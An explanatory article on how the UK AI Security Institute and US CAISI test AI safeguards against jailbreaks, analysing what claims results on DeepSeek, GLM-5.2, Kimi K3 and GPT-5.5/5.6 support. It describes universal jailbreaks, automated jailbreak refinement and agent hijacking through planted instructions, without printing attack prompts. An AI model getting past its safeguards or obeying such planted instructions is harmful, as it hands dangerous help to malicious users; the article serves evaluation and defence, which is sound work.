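# What claims a government evaluation of model safeguards can honestly support

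## What are model safeguards, and how do governments test them?

A model safeguard is a technical measure that stops users from getting harmful help from an AI model. Large language models learn from vast collections of text, and they pick up facts about pathogens, explosives and hacking. Developers use safeguards so that they can sell a model that teaches chemistry but doesn't help users poison people. Separating the two uses is hard because the same model has the knowledge for both.

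The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) test whether attackers can break these safeguards. Their findings can now affect release decisions, and the US government has already acted on a jailbreak of Claude Fable 5, a commercial model from Anthropic. But a government test lasts days or weeks, while people can attack a released model for as long as they like. If testers fail to break a safeguard, it may be strong, or they may have needed more time.

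### Safeguards and jailbreaks

Developers usually combine several safeguards. Refusal training changes the model itself by rewarding it for declining harmful requests. Developers may also add classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that check requests and outputs and block those they classify as harmful. Account controls, such as identity checks and bans, limit who can use the system. Monitoring tracks usage over time and can detect patterns that aren't visible in any single message.

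The AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, a set of recommendations that predates the institute's renaming in February 2025, sorts safeguards by function. "System safeguards" prevent someone with access from getting harmful behaviour out of the system, "access safeguards" keep that person out altogether, and "maintenance safeguards" keep the other measures effective over time. Refusal training and classifiers are system safeguards, and a ban is an access safeguard. Protection against theft of the model falls outside the scheme. A test result may cover only some of these safeguards. If a developer exempts the testers' accounts from bans so that they can work undisturbed, the test measures only the system safeguards, whereas a real attacker would also risk being banned.

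A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. One success may mean little. Models answer with some randomness, so a jailbreak that works once may not work again, and the harmful reply may be vague, wrong or no more useful than what a library offers. A universal jailbreak, which works across a wide range of harmful requests in a domain such as biological weapons, is more serious. Anyone attempting a complicated crime has many questions to ask, and a universal jailbreak saves them from having to find a new way past the safeguards for each one. Whoever finds it can also share it with people who couldn't find one themselves.

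Testers must decide how wide "a wide range" has to be. They need a list of requests and a standard for what counts as a harmful answer. With a longer list or a stricter standard, fewer jailbreaks count as universal, even if the system being tested hasn't changed.

### The two government bodies and their access

The AI Security Institute (AISI) is a research organisation within Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Its tasks include testing leading AI systems before their public release. The government founded it in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. Two years later, it had tested more than 30 models, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, a written answer to Parliament by the minister Kanishka Narayan (2025).

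CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the US Department of Commerce. It announced its first testing agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024 and has since renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, as MeriTalk reported in *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. The agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI followed in May 2026, when CAISI said it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. The centre has since changed its name, and NIST's official description under the new name, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, assigns it unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may endanger national security, with a focus on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons.

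The 30 models and 40 evaluations are not counts of safeguard tests, because much of this work measures capability, meaning what a model could do for a malicious user if it had no safeguards. Developers frequently give CAISI models with reduced or removed safeguards for this purpose, according to NIST's May 2026 announcement, *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Results from such a model don't show whether the public version's safeguards hold. The voluntary tests whose details the Trump administration settled in August 2026 don't show this either, because they measure hacking ability, as Rozen (2026) reported in *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*. In September the administration had still not published the framework for those tests, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

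CAISI receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's budget, according to the Associated Press in ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). In November 2026 it had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its reports on how safely particular systems performed, and former officials described a request that its staff report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that the White House could alter or mute findings to suit the industry. Others expect the centre to gain prominence, and perhaps money, from being closer to the president. By early December the centre was publishing guidance again, with NIST inviting comments on draft practices for evaluating "uplift", the extra help that a model gives to someone attempting a task. But this guidance covers methods, and without published findings on named systems, outsiders cannot tell whether CAISI found nothing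 or withheld what it found.

Both bodies depend on the companies' consent. AISI gets early access to models under voluntary agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and others (Sandle, Reuters, August 2026). It has no legal power to compel a company to share a model, and giving it that power would take legislation (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, 2026).

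This arrangement was briefly interrupted in September 2026. Politico reported on 24 September that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from AISI until the US government had tested them. According to Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, and its stated aim was to ensure that American systems were secure before partners saw the models. Anthropic had already withheld one model, Mythos 5.1. The news came two days after the companies launched Claude Opus 5.5 and two GPT-6 models, and Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, called it AISI's second blow of the month. The White House then reversed its position, and American developers could again give AISI early access without going against the administration's wishes, according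 to a Telegraph report of 11 October that Reuters relayed in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days.

The episode had nothing to do with the quality of anyone's safeguards. A model may go untested because two governments have quarrelled over who tests it first, so the lack of an AISI evaluation does not count against it. The public also cannot easily learn which models AISI has tested. When asked in January 2026 whether the institute had received early access to four named companies' latest models, the minister replied that the government does not give a running commentary on testing (Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*).

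In October 2026 the British government tabled a clause for the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would give it broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their platforms, according to *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026). A month later, in *Guardrails for growth* (2026), the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee listed the lack of statutory powers for model access among the gaps in British regulation.

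### How a safeguard evaluation proceeds

AISI's principles set out five steps, and they address the developer, who carries most of them out.

The developer begins by stating what the safeguards must achieve. In AISI's example, a developer whose usage policy forbids malicious cyber attacks requires its safeguards to prevent users from carrying out such attacks with the model. AISI advises the developer to also specify which attackers it has in mind and what it assumes about them. Without these details the requirement can hardly be tested, because a safeguard that stops an amateur who tries for an afternoon may not stop a funded team that tries for a month.

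Next the developer describes the safeguards it plans to use. Some details are commercially sensitive, and AISI accepts that not every party will see all of them. An outside tester may therefore know less about the system than its developer does.

The third step is to gather evidence. Much of it comes from red-teaming, or testing a system by attacking it as an adversary would. The red team can attack all the safeguards together or a single component, such as one classifier. Developers can also test the system on existing datasets of harmful requests, or use AI tools to search for weak points. A dataset takes little effort to rerun and makes comparison easy, but it is fixed, whereas a human red team can change its approach after each failure. AISI wants third parties to produce some of the evidence themselves or assess the developer's.

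The fourth step is to plan repeat assessments, because new jailbreaks appear after release and a safeguard that was adequate at launch can become inadequate. In the last step, the developer uses the evidence and the plan to argue that the safeguards meet the requirement and will continue to meet it. AISI sees value in showing this argument to outside reviewers and in publishing it, with redactions if necessary.

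A government test fits mainly into the third step. It supplies evidence, and under AISI's scheme the developer decides whether that evidence is sufficient. A press release saying that AISI tested a model therefore doesn't mean that AISI judged the model's safeguards sufficient, though a hurried reader could easily think so.

Producing this evidence also takes time and effort. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, which the AI Security Institute (AISI) published before its renaming, describes three tiers of testing. Automated tests take a few days, or one to two weeks with checking and reporting. A standard evaluation, which adds manual work, new attack strategies and some expert red-teaming, takes one to two weeks. Full expert red-teaming can take several weeks, and AISI reserved it for large jumps in capability or worrying results from the lower tiers. The experts either probe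 a defined scenario, such as the steps of a particular crime, or start from a broad goal and see how far they can get with the model's help. Because this takes so much human effort, red-teaming often covers fewer areas than automated tests do, and testers usually try each scenario only once. AISI presented the tiers as an ideal it was still working toward. It left open how far quick tests can replace slower ones, and warned that a quick test might miss something.

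Judging whether safeguards are sufficient is harder still. In *An example safety case for safeguards against misuse*, Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues describe existing evaluations as a patchwork that is often difficult to connect to real decisions. They propose a "safety case", an explicit argument from test results to a conclusion about risk. In their example, a hypothetical developer has a red team estimate how much effort it takes to evade the safeguards, then enters the estimate into a quantitative model of how much misuse that effort would deter. This method makes the developer write down its assumptions, but it does not set an agreed pass mark, and nobody else has set one. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a technical report from the research centre GovAI, starts by observing that there is no agreed way to judge whether safeguards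 are effective or how they compare across models. Two developers could therefore follow all five steps faithfully and hold themselves to very different standards.

### Testing in order to repair

Much of the governments' work has been more like debugging than a final examination of a finished product. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (September 2025) describes about a year of joint work on Constitutional Classifiers, which the company uses to detect and block jailbreaks. Each government body tested several successive versions, on models including Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, before those models went on sale, and the testing continued afterwards.

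The testers had far more access than a customer has. Anthropic gave them prototypes of safeguards it had not yet deployed, along with versions of the models that ranged from unprotected to fully protected, so they could develop an attack against a weak version and refine it against stronger ones. It also gave them details of the safeguards' design, a record of known vulnerabilities, the specific requests that Anthropic prohibits, and direct access to the classifiers' scores. At critical periods, the testers and Anthropic communicated daily.

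The testers found a range of vulnerabilities, including several universal jailbreaks. One of these led Anthropic to restructure the architecture of its safeguards, because patching that single attack would have left the underlying weakness in place. Another came from an automated system the testers had built, which improved a less effective jailbreak step by step. Anthropic patched some of the flaws and was still using the latest findings to improve its defences when it wrote its account. OpenAI also reported voluntary work with both bodies that autumn (Whittaker, *Government–industry collaboration to improve frontier AI model security*). In March 2026 the British minister told Parliament that AISI's testing had found a large number of vulnerabilities in models (Narayan).

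Anthropic is describing its own work, and it gives no working hours, team sizes or success rates. Its account is still good evidence of what the testing was for. The system changed while the testers were attacking it, in response to what they found. A jailbreak from the early months is therefore evidence about a prototype that customers may never have used, and the only evidence about the repaired version comes from testing done after the repair. Such testing can make a product much safer without showing how safe it now is.

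### Five kinds of claim

Evaluators, companies and ministers do make such statements, and the statements differ in how much evidence they need.

1. "A jailbreak exists." One demonstrated success proves this, provided that the testers say which version they attacked and what they counted as success.

2. "This system is harder to break than that one." This is a comparison, and it needs two tests that are alike in the skill of the attackers, the time and access they had, and the standard for a harmful answer. A system can look stronger merely because its testers were more tired.

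3. "Breaking it took this much effort." Here the testers report a measurement, commonly the hours that a team worked before it had a jailbreak of a stated kind. The figure belongs to that team. A group with the privileges that Anthropic granted might need a fraction of the time that a stranger with an ordinary account would, and a more gifted stranger might need less than either.

4. "We found no jailbreak." This describes a search, and it can be perfectly true of a system that has a jailbreak in it. Its worth depends on how hard the testers looked and whether they adapted their attacks to the defence in front of them.

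5. "The system is secure." This takes in attackers whom the testers never met and methods that nobody has yet devised. The AI Security Institute declined to go so far in its early lessons: in its view the science was "too nascent" for independent evaluations to serve as certification, by which it meant confident assurance that a particular system is safe.

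## What have government evaluators said about safeguards so far?

In May 2024, UK AISI called the leading models it had tested "highly vulnerable to basic jailbreaks". The finding appeared in the institute's first technical post, published when it was six months old, which AISI describes as a snapshot of its tests. The tests covered cyber, chemical, biological and agent capabilities, and the effectiveness of safeguards.

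Testers can readily support the kind of claim that sentence makes. When a simple method gets past a safeguard, the finding doesn't depend on whether the testers had enough skill or time, because more of either could only have made the result worse for the safeguard. To justify the word "highly", testers need a success rate over a range of requests. But the finding concerns the models of spring 2024. AISI's testers have since needed hours where they once needed minutes, and the finding is not evidence about a model released in 2026.

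### CAISI on Chinese models

Since the US centre took the name CAISI in June 2025, every model named in the assessments on NIST's list of its publications has come from a Chinese company. President Trump's AI Action Plan directs the centre to evaluate Chinese models. Most of these models are "open-weight", meaning the developer publishes the weights (the numbers a model acquires in training) and anyone can download and run a copy. A developer's classifiers and account bans work only on its own service, so someone who runs a private copy faces only the refusals trained into the model, and can try to remove those too.

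CAISI published the earliest of these assessments on 30 September 2025. It compared three DeepSeek models (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) with four American ones (OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4). According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, R1-0528 responded to 94% of overtly malicious requests under "a common jailbreaking technique", compared with 8% for the US reference models. CAISI concluded that DeepSeek's models are "far more susceptible to jailbreaking attacks than U.S. models".

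A gap of 86 percentage points is too wide to blame on chance or small differences in set-up. R1-0528 was DeepSeek's most secure model, so the choice of model did not exaggerate the gap. The evidence is weaker for CAISI's claim about "jailbreaking attacks" in general, because CAISI tested a common technique. An attacker will not keep using a trick that fails on GPT-5, and the 8% figure measures only how the US models coped with methods already in circulation. *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* (Ticong, 2025) reports that CAISI used public jailbreak prompts, and gives ranges of 95 to 100% for DeepSeek and 5 to 12% for the US models. CAISI's evidence would have fully supported the narrower claim "far more susceptible to common jailbreaks".

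Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick went much further in the same announcement, saying the report showed why "relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted". A jailbreak rate does little to support this. Jailbreaks endanger the people a malicious user targets, wherever they live, and a stranger's ability to jailbreak another copy of DeepSeek adds no risk for a firm that uses the model to sort its invoices. The firm has more reason to worry about agent hijacking, in which hostile instructions planted in an email or document take over a model working for someone. NIST reports that agents built on R1-0528 were on average 12 times more likely than US ones to follow such instructions. The two findings are easy to confuse. Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) quoted a reaction that the evaluation had confirmed an old warning that Chinese models are "easier to subvert",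 which could refer to either jailbreaking or hijacking.

CAISI wrote more carefully about GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Beijing company Z.ai released on 16 June 2026. Its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) is a sober 21-page document, and the appendix gives enough detail for a reader to reconstruct most of the safeguard tests. Political pressure on the centre had not obviously eased by then. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing The Information, reported that Lutnick had invited two White House officials to help manage the centre.

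For the hacking test, CAISI wrote 30 requests on topics such as planning attacks, developing exploits and evading defences. It gave each request a clearly malicious or unauthorised purpose, because security professionals do much of the same work legitimately. CAISI counted how often each model complied, then counted again using whichever of 30 public jailbreaks was most effective on that model. It also measured how much relevant detail the answers contained.

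GLM-5.2 refused most of these requests with or without a jailbreak, and the best jailbreak tended to make its answers less detailed. But it never refused when CAISI gave it ten tasks from ExploitBench, a public test in which a model has up to 300 turns to build a working attack from a known flaw in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine. It also answered sensitive biology questions at a much higher rate than the US models, though at a lower rate than other Chinese models. The biology test scored compliance and detail but not accuracy, so a fluent wrong answer counted against a model as much as a correct one.

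CAISI inferred from the two hacking results that the safeguards do not fully prevent help with offensive work when nobody states a malicious purpose. Ten tasks are enough to support the claim that such a gap exists, and only refusals on all ten could have cast serious doubt on it.

CAISI's wording on robustness is less settled. In its section on hijacking, it judged GLM-5.2 "probably more robust" than other open-weight models. In the executive summary, which covers hijacking and jailbreaking together, it said the model "appears potentially more robust" than the other Chinese open-weight models it had evaluated. The weaker phrase suits the jailbreak evidence. For hijacking, CAISI tried 31 public attacks and also ran an automated system that develops new attacks against each model. It tested jailbreaks with only the public list and no adaptive attack, and with 30 requests, a single answer moves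 the result by more than three percentage points.

A smaller problem is that CAISI may have used the same 30 requests to choose the best jailbreak and to score it. In the hijacking test, it chose each model's best attack on one set of scenarios and measured it on another, but it describes no such split for the jailbreaks. Without a split, the best jailbreak's score would be somewhat too high, because part of its success would be luck. This would affect every model and probably wouldn't change their ranking. CAISI's verbal hedges are harder to use, because it attaches no numbers to "probably" or "potentially" and readers can only guess how much they differ in likelihood.

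The most important qualification is that CAISI presented its results for open-weight models as a lower bound on how easily people can misuse them. The results measure misuse "through prompting alone", but users can also alter the weights of these models to remove their refusals, and CAISI did not test any altered copies. CAISI's reasoning is sound, but the results are also a lower bound for an attacker who uses only prompts, because thirty public jailbreaks do not cover every way of prompting a model. The same is true of the closed US models in the comparison, although CAISI used the phrase "lower bound" only for the open ones.

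AISI made a similar distinction in October 2026, when it tested a different safeguard, removing dangerous material from the training data of open-weight biological models. It found this filtering effective for protein models but "not necessarily durable against fine-tuning" (UK AISI's summary). From that qualification, readers can see that the favourable result does not cover an attacker who has the weights and trains the model further.

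Two weeks before CAISI finished its assessment of GLM-5.2, Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) cited Jason Baker of GuidePoint Security, who reported talk in Russian-language forums about how easy the model was to jailbreak for hacking tasks. CAISI called it "moderately robust to public jailbreaks". The forum talk is anecdotal, and both accounts could be right. The forums may circulate methods that were not among the 30 CAISI tested, and the ExploitBench result suggests that hackers who don't reveal their motives may not need a jailbreak at all.

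On 23 July 2026, six days after CAISI published its GLM-5.2 findings, UK AISI and CAISI issued a joint assessment of Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI had released the week before. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) has one finding on safeguards, that they "did not prevent it from attempting cyber exploit development or offensive cyber operations". The evidence was a by-product of capability tests, in which Kimi K3 worked through 41 ExploitBench tasks and made ten attempts at a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, completing it once.

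A model that completes an attack has not refused, so the sentence is accurate, but it claims little. The evaluators gave no refusal rate and reported no jailbreak tests. They said that Moonshot's hosting arrangements had limited which tests they could run, but not whether the hosted version had its own classifiers. "Kimi K3's safeguards" might therefore mean only the refusals trained into the model, or all the protections on the hosted version, including any classifiers. Once the weights were public, only the trained refusals would still matter.

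### Did the US and Chinese models face equal conditions?

For the main capability tests in its GLM-5.2 assessment, CAISI used versions of the American models without their outer safeguards. For the safeguard tests, it used the public configuration, including any classifiers the developer had set up for hacking or biology, and reached the models through cloud services. It ran GLM-5.2 and the other Chinese models on its own servers throughout, with no safeguards beyond those in the weights. CAISI disclosed all this and warned that tests of the Chinese companies' own services might give different results, especially on safeguards.

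The safeguard comparison thus sets a complete American product against a Chinese model without the surrounding product. This fairly represents what is available to someone planning a crime, who can download GLM-5.2 but not GPT-5.5. But it is a poor measure of which company builds better safeguards, because CAISI did not check what filters, if any, Z.ai runs on its own service.

The GLM-5.2 safeguard tests also don't support a clean comparison between countries, because the US models tested (GPT-5.5 and three versions of Opus) were all closed and the Chinese ones were all open-weight. No analysis of the results can separate the effect of the developer's nationality from the effect of publishing the weights. Testing an American open-weight model on the same servers would have helped.

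CAISI's four US systems in 2025 included an open-weight model, gpt-oss, but NIST's summary reports a single figure of 8% for the US reference models. Ticong writes that CAISI ran the models' weights locally instead of using the vendors' services. That can be true only of DeepSeek's models and gpt-oss, because OpenAI and Anthropic have not released the weights of GPT-5 and Opus 4. The 2025 comparison therefore also mixed open and closed systems.

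The attacks were closer to equal. CAISI picked the best of the 30 jailbreaks separately for each model, which is better than trying one prompt on all of them, since a prompt written for one model may fail on another for trivial reasons. But developers can also see public jailbreaks, and can train a model to refuse them or a classifier to recognise them. A model may therefore resist all 30 only because its developer prepared for them.

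The fairest comparison in the GLM-5.2 assessment is among the Chinese open-weight models, which CAISI ran on the same servers, with nothing added and against the same attacks. CAISI hedged that comparison with "potentially", but it stated without a hedge that GLM-5.2's safeguards block fewer sensitive biology questions than those of the US models, even though the conditions for that comparison were much less alike. The larger gap between GLM-5.2 and the US models may justify the firmer wording, provided that readers take the claim to be about products as people can obtain them.

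Companies make comparisons of this kind too. CAISI published an assessment of the next model, GLM-5.3, in September 2026, and twelve days later Anthropic published its own, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026). It reports that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time in simulated tests, and that the same attacks failed against safeguarded Claude models. A competitor can demonstrate successful attacks like those on GLM-5.3 as well as anyone. The failed attacks on Claude are weaker evidence that its safeguards work, because attacks that suit one model may not suit another, and Anthropic had good reason to be content when these failed.

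### AISI on GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6

Unlike CAISI's benchmark results, AISI's published findings on OpenAI's models come from expert attackers who keep working until they get past the safeguards. In April 2026, OpenAI reported AISI's finding on GPT-5.5 in the model's system card, the document where a developer describes a model and how it was tested. OpenAI wrote that AISI had found a universal jailbreak that produced prohibited content "across all malicious cyber queries OpenAI provided", including in longer exchanges where the model acts as an agent. The attack took "six hours of expert red-teaming" to develop.

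This is strong evidence for a narrow claim: a skilled team found, within a working day, a jailbreak that worked on every hacking request on OpenAI's list. The card doesn't give the length of the list or the size of the team, and it doesn't specify whether the six hours are elapsed time or the experts' combined hours. It also doesn't describe the testers' access, so the figure is a poor guide to how long an outsider would have needed.

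OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times, but AISI could not verify the final configuration because of "a configuration issue in the version provided". The government's last finding on GPT-5.5's safeguards, as OpenAI reports it, therefore applies to a system that OpenAI later changed. In the next paragraph of the card, OpenAI describes separate campaigns by external red-teamers and reports that the final launch configuration blocked all the verified high-severity jailbreaks "from these campaigns". That claim does not cover AISI's jailbreak, and the card contains no statement that AISI confirmed a fix for it.

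AISI also published the finding, within about two weeks, in a post mainly about GPT-5.5's hacking ability. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* summarises the post in nearly the same terms as the card, so evaluator and developer appear to agree on the facts. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* is less exact. It places the configuration issue "in the deployed version", but OpenAI had said it was in the version given to AISI. The Decoder's account would mean that OpenAI shipped a faulty product, while OpenAI's means that AISI lost the chance to check whether the product was sound.

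GPT-5.5 was also one of the reference models in CAISI's GLM-5.2 assessment three months later. A model can do well against 30 public jailbreaks even if experts can break its safeguards in six hours. AISI's single success is therefore better evidence than any score on the public list of whether GPT-5.5's safeguards would stop a capable attacker, at least for the version AISI attacked.

The system card for GPT-5.6, which OpenAI released in July 2026, describes several rounds in which AISI reported jailbreaks and OpenAI improved the system in response. OpenAI wrote that AISI had found universal jailbreaks for hacking "in all rounds thus far", including some that let the model complete long tasks such as finding vulnerabilities and building exploits. The testers often needed only hours to find them. Unlike some jailbreaks, which make a model's answers worse, these appeared to leave the model's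 abilities intact on public hacking benchmarks.

AISI had what OpenAI calls grey-box access, or partial knowledge of the system's inner workings. The testers saw the exact wording of the policy that the safeguards enforce, the written reasoning of the model that monitors conversations, and the classifiers' verdicts as they attacked. Real attackers have none of this information, so they might need much longer. But AISI's speed is strong evidence that the safeguards are not hard to break for someone who understands them.

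The other tests in the same card came out better for OpenAI. The company used more than 700,000 GPU hours on automated searches for universal jailbreaks. In its first internal campaign, the best jailbreak let the model solve 10% of the tasks in CyberGym, a hacking benchmark, with every safeguard switched on. After further work by OpenAI, the figure fell to 0% "for this attack". Four private red-teaming organisations also tested the safeguards for more than a month, with similarly deep access, and OpenAI reports that it had mitigated all their findings before launch. OpenAI makes a weaker claim about AISI's jailbreaks, saying that it "has worked to reproduce and mitigate" the specific ones AISI reported. It adds that AISI expects further red-teaming to find similar jailbreaks.

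That expectation is a well-founded prediction, because OpenAI repaired the system between rounds and the testers got through again each time. The strength of the evidence depends on the number of rounds, which the card doesn't give. Two successes out of two would be weaker evidence than eight out of eight.

OpenAI nonetheless concluded that the safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk of severe harm. It concedes that some universal jailbreaks probably exist for any model, and aims to make attackers spend "considerable time and effort" finding them. It also relies on monitoring and bans to catch people who get through. AISI took only hours, which is hard to reconcile with that aim unless its privileged access explains most of the speed, and nobody has published a test that would show how much it does. The same question applies to the updated versions of two GPT-5.6 models that followed the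 July launch in August, with what OpenAI describes as the same set of safeguards.

### What the evaluators disclosed, and who published it

| Case | Effort | Configuration | Attacks and requests | Stated uncertainty | Published by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, 2025 (NIST's summary) | Not stated | Model versions named, hosting not described | One "common" technique, number of requests not stated | None | Evaluator |
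| GLM-5.2 | Number of jailbreaks, no working hours | Stated in full | 30 hacking requests, best of 30 public jailbreaks | "Probably", "potentially", "lower bound" | Evaluator |
| Kimi K3 | Not stated | Stated for US models, unclear for Kimi K3 | No jailbreak tests reported | "Preliminary" | Both evaluators |
| GPT-5.5 | Six hours of expert work | Testers' access not described | One universal jailbreak, number of requests not stated | Final version not verified | Developer and evaluator |
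| GPT-5.6 | "Often" within hours | Testers' access described | Universal jailbreaks in every round, number of rounds not stated | AISI expects more jailbreaks | Developer |

The two sets of results do not show whether GLM-5.2 or GPT-5.5 would resist the same experts longer, because nobody has published how many hours of expert work were spent on GLM-5.2. CAISI's fullest assessment describes the attacks but omits the working time. The findings on OpenAI's models give that time, but include little detail about the requests.

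The GPT-5.6 finding is the most damaging of the five for an American company, and it was published by that company, OpenAI. UK AISI's list of its own posts, which runs to late October 2026, includes none devoted to GPT-5.6's safeguards. OpenAI deserves credit for publishing the result, and it probably didn't invent something so unflattering. But OpenAI also chose what to leave out, and its account of AISI's work omits the number of rounds, the list of requests and the definition of "universal". Anthropic's account of its year with the two government bodies had similar gaps.

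Evaluators also leave out details when they summarize their own work. AISI's one-line description of its GPT-5.5 post mentions the model's hacking ability but not the jailbreak. On the web page for its GLM-5.2 assessment, CAISI (2026) kept "probably" and "potentially" and warned plainly that people who host an open-weight model themselves can get around its safeguards, but it left out the 30 requests and 30 jailbreaks. It also repeated that GLM-5.2 blocks fewer sensitive biology questions than the US models, without mentioning that the US models had their developers' outer safeguards switched on and GLM-5.2 had none.

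## What does it show when testers find a jailbreak?

A jailbreak that testers can reproduce proves that a safeguard has a weakness, regardless of how long they took to find it or how much inside knowledge they had. The finding still holds for the version they tested even if later attempts fail, but it may not apply to a changed version of the system.

Testers need to reproduce a jailbreak because a model's answers to the same prompt can differ widely. For *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* (2025), researchers generated ten answers to each jailbreak prompt and scored them for harmfulness. For most prompts, all ten answers got the same score, but for nearly one in five, the scores included both the lowest and the highest possible. A single trial can therefore mislead testers whether the jailbreak works or fails. Testers can easily miss a jailbreak that works one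 time in five if they try it only once, but an attacker can keep sending it until it works or the developer bans the account.

Finding a jailbreak does not show how much harm would follow. The December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) warns that a model's compliance with harmful requests may not indicate risk, because the answers may be wrong or too difficult for a novice to use. AISI's own jailbreaks partly address the concern about wrong answers, since they reliably extracted forbidden information that was about as accurate as what a similar model without safeguards would have given, but the user must still be able to act on it.

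A jailbreak found by experts also doesn't show how easily other people would find one. AISI expects a novice would need far longer than its own staff. But the novice may not have to search at all if an expert shares a universal jailbreak.

By late 2025, AISI had found a universal jailbreak in every system it had tested. Finding another therefore does little to distinguish a strong safeguard from a weak one, so evaluators now measure how much effort the jailbreak took.

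### Time to jailbreak

AISI's best-known figures compare two leading systems released six months apart. An expert needed 10 minutes to find and apply a publicly known attack on the older system, while attacking the newer one took over seven hours and required a new universal jailbreak, a difference in time that AISI described as roughly 40-fold. Both tests concerned biological misuse, and the two attacks performed about equally well.

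Xander Davies, whose team at AISI does this work, gave two further comparisons in his talk *State of Jailbreaks*. The team needed about five hours to jailbreak one model for biological misuse, but only about 10 minutes for other kinds of harm. Across developers, some of the latest models took about 30 minutes to jailbreak and others about five hours. Developers have concentrated their effort on a few dangerous subjects, so "this model took five hours" means little unless the evaluator names the subject. Davies called time "a pretty rough metric" and said the team was working on better ones.

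The publicity left out these cautions. The British government's press release, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, said that the time needed to find a jailbreak had risen from minutes to hours "between model generations", a "roughly 40-fold improvement". Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body* described the rise as "across multiple model generations". AISI had timed two systems and had not said that they came from the same developer. It had also warned that progress was much more limited for some systems and for subjects outside biology. It had found almost no correlation between a model's general capability and its resistance to attack, so a newer generation is not necessarily safer.

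The time needed to find a jailbreak depends heavily on what the testers already know. The 10-minute figure leaves out the time somebody else spent inventing the public attack. Once a team has invented an attack, it can try that attack on the next system within minutes, so the order in which it tests two systems can change how long each one takes.

Testers' skill also makes a large difference. For *AI Security Leaderboard*, a report by the safety non-profit FAR.AI, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) tested 1,000 randomly assembled jailbreaks and 500 that experts had assembled from the same set of components. They called a jailbreak universal if it succeeded more than 75% of the time in at least one of five areas, such as chemical weapons or hacking. Against xAI's Grok 4.5, 63 of the random jailbreaks (6%) and 385 of the expert ones (77%) met this standard. Against Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro,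 18 of the random jailbreaks (2%) and 231 of the expert ones (46%) did.

Timm and colleagues also reported effort in dollars, which are easier to compare across teams than hours. Random search cost about $58 per universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. These are the prices for someone who already has FAR.AI's toolkit. Using the same toolkit, Timm and colleagues found no universal jailbreak in GPT-5.5, which AISI's experts had broken in six hours. Both results can be right, because Timm and colleagues excluded attacks that adapt to the target's responses.

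The time needed to find a jailbreak also depends on the testers' access and on how they define success. AISI's strictest timings end when a jailbreak extracts information nearly as accurate as an unprotected model's. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), on a newer version of Anthropic's classifiers, sets eight target questions and accepts an answer that earns at least half of an unprotected model's score. An attack whose answers earn 60% of that score would meet this standard but fall far short of AISI's. AISI has also described universal jailbreaks in two ways. Its full report describes them as working across a range of malicious requests, while its shorter post, *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*, refers to a range of request categories. The seven-hour jailbreak came from a test of biological misuse alone, so it fits the first description better.

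Finally, the time it takes to find a jailbreak depends on how testers count it. They could start the clock at the first prompt, or earlier, when the team begins to read about the system or build its tools. If three people work for two hours, that could count as two hours or six. In the red-teaming for *Constitutional Classifiers++*, participants reported their own development times, and people are not very good at remembering how long they spent on things that didn't work.

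### How much can one timing support?

Suppose that these matters are all settled and a team finds a universal jailbreak after exactly six hours. With different luck, the same team might have found it in one hour or in fifty. How far the times would spread depends on a statistical model, and the simplest is the exponential distribution. It assumes that the chance of success in the next hour is the same no matter how long the team has already searched. If the average discovery time is *m* hours, the chance of finding a jailbreak within *t* hours is

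1 − e^(−*t*/*m*).

A 95% interval for *m* contains every average for which six hours would be neither surprisingly quick nor surprisingly slow. If the true average were 237 hours, the team would have had only a 2.5% chance of finishing within six hours (6 ÷ 0.0253 = 237). If it were 1.6 hours, the team would have had only a 2.5% chance of still searching after six hours (6 ÷ 3.69 = 1.6). The interval therefore runs from about 1.6 hours to 237 hours, which is almost six working weeks.

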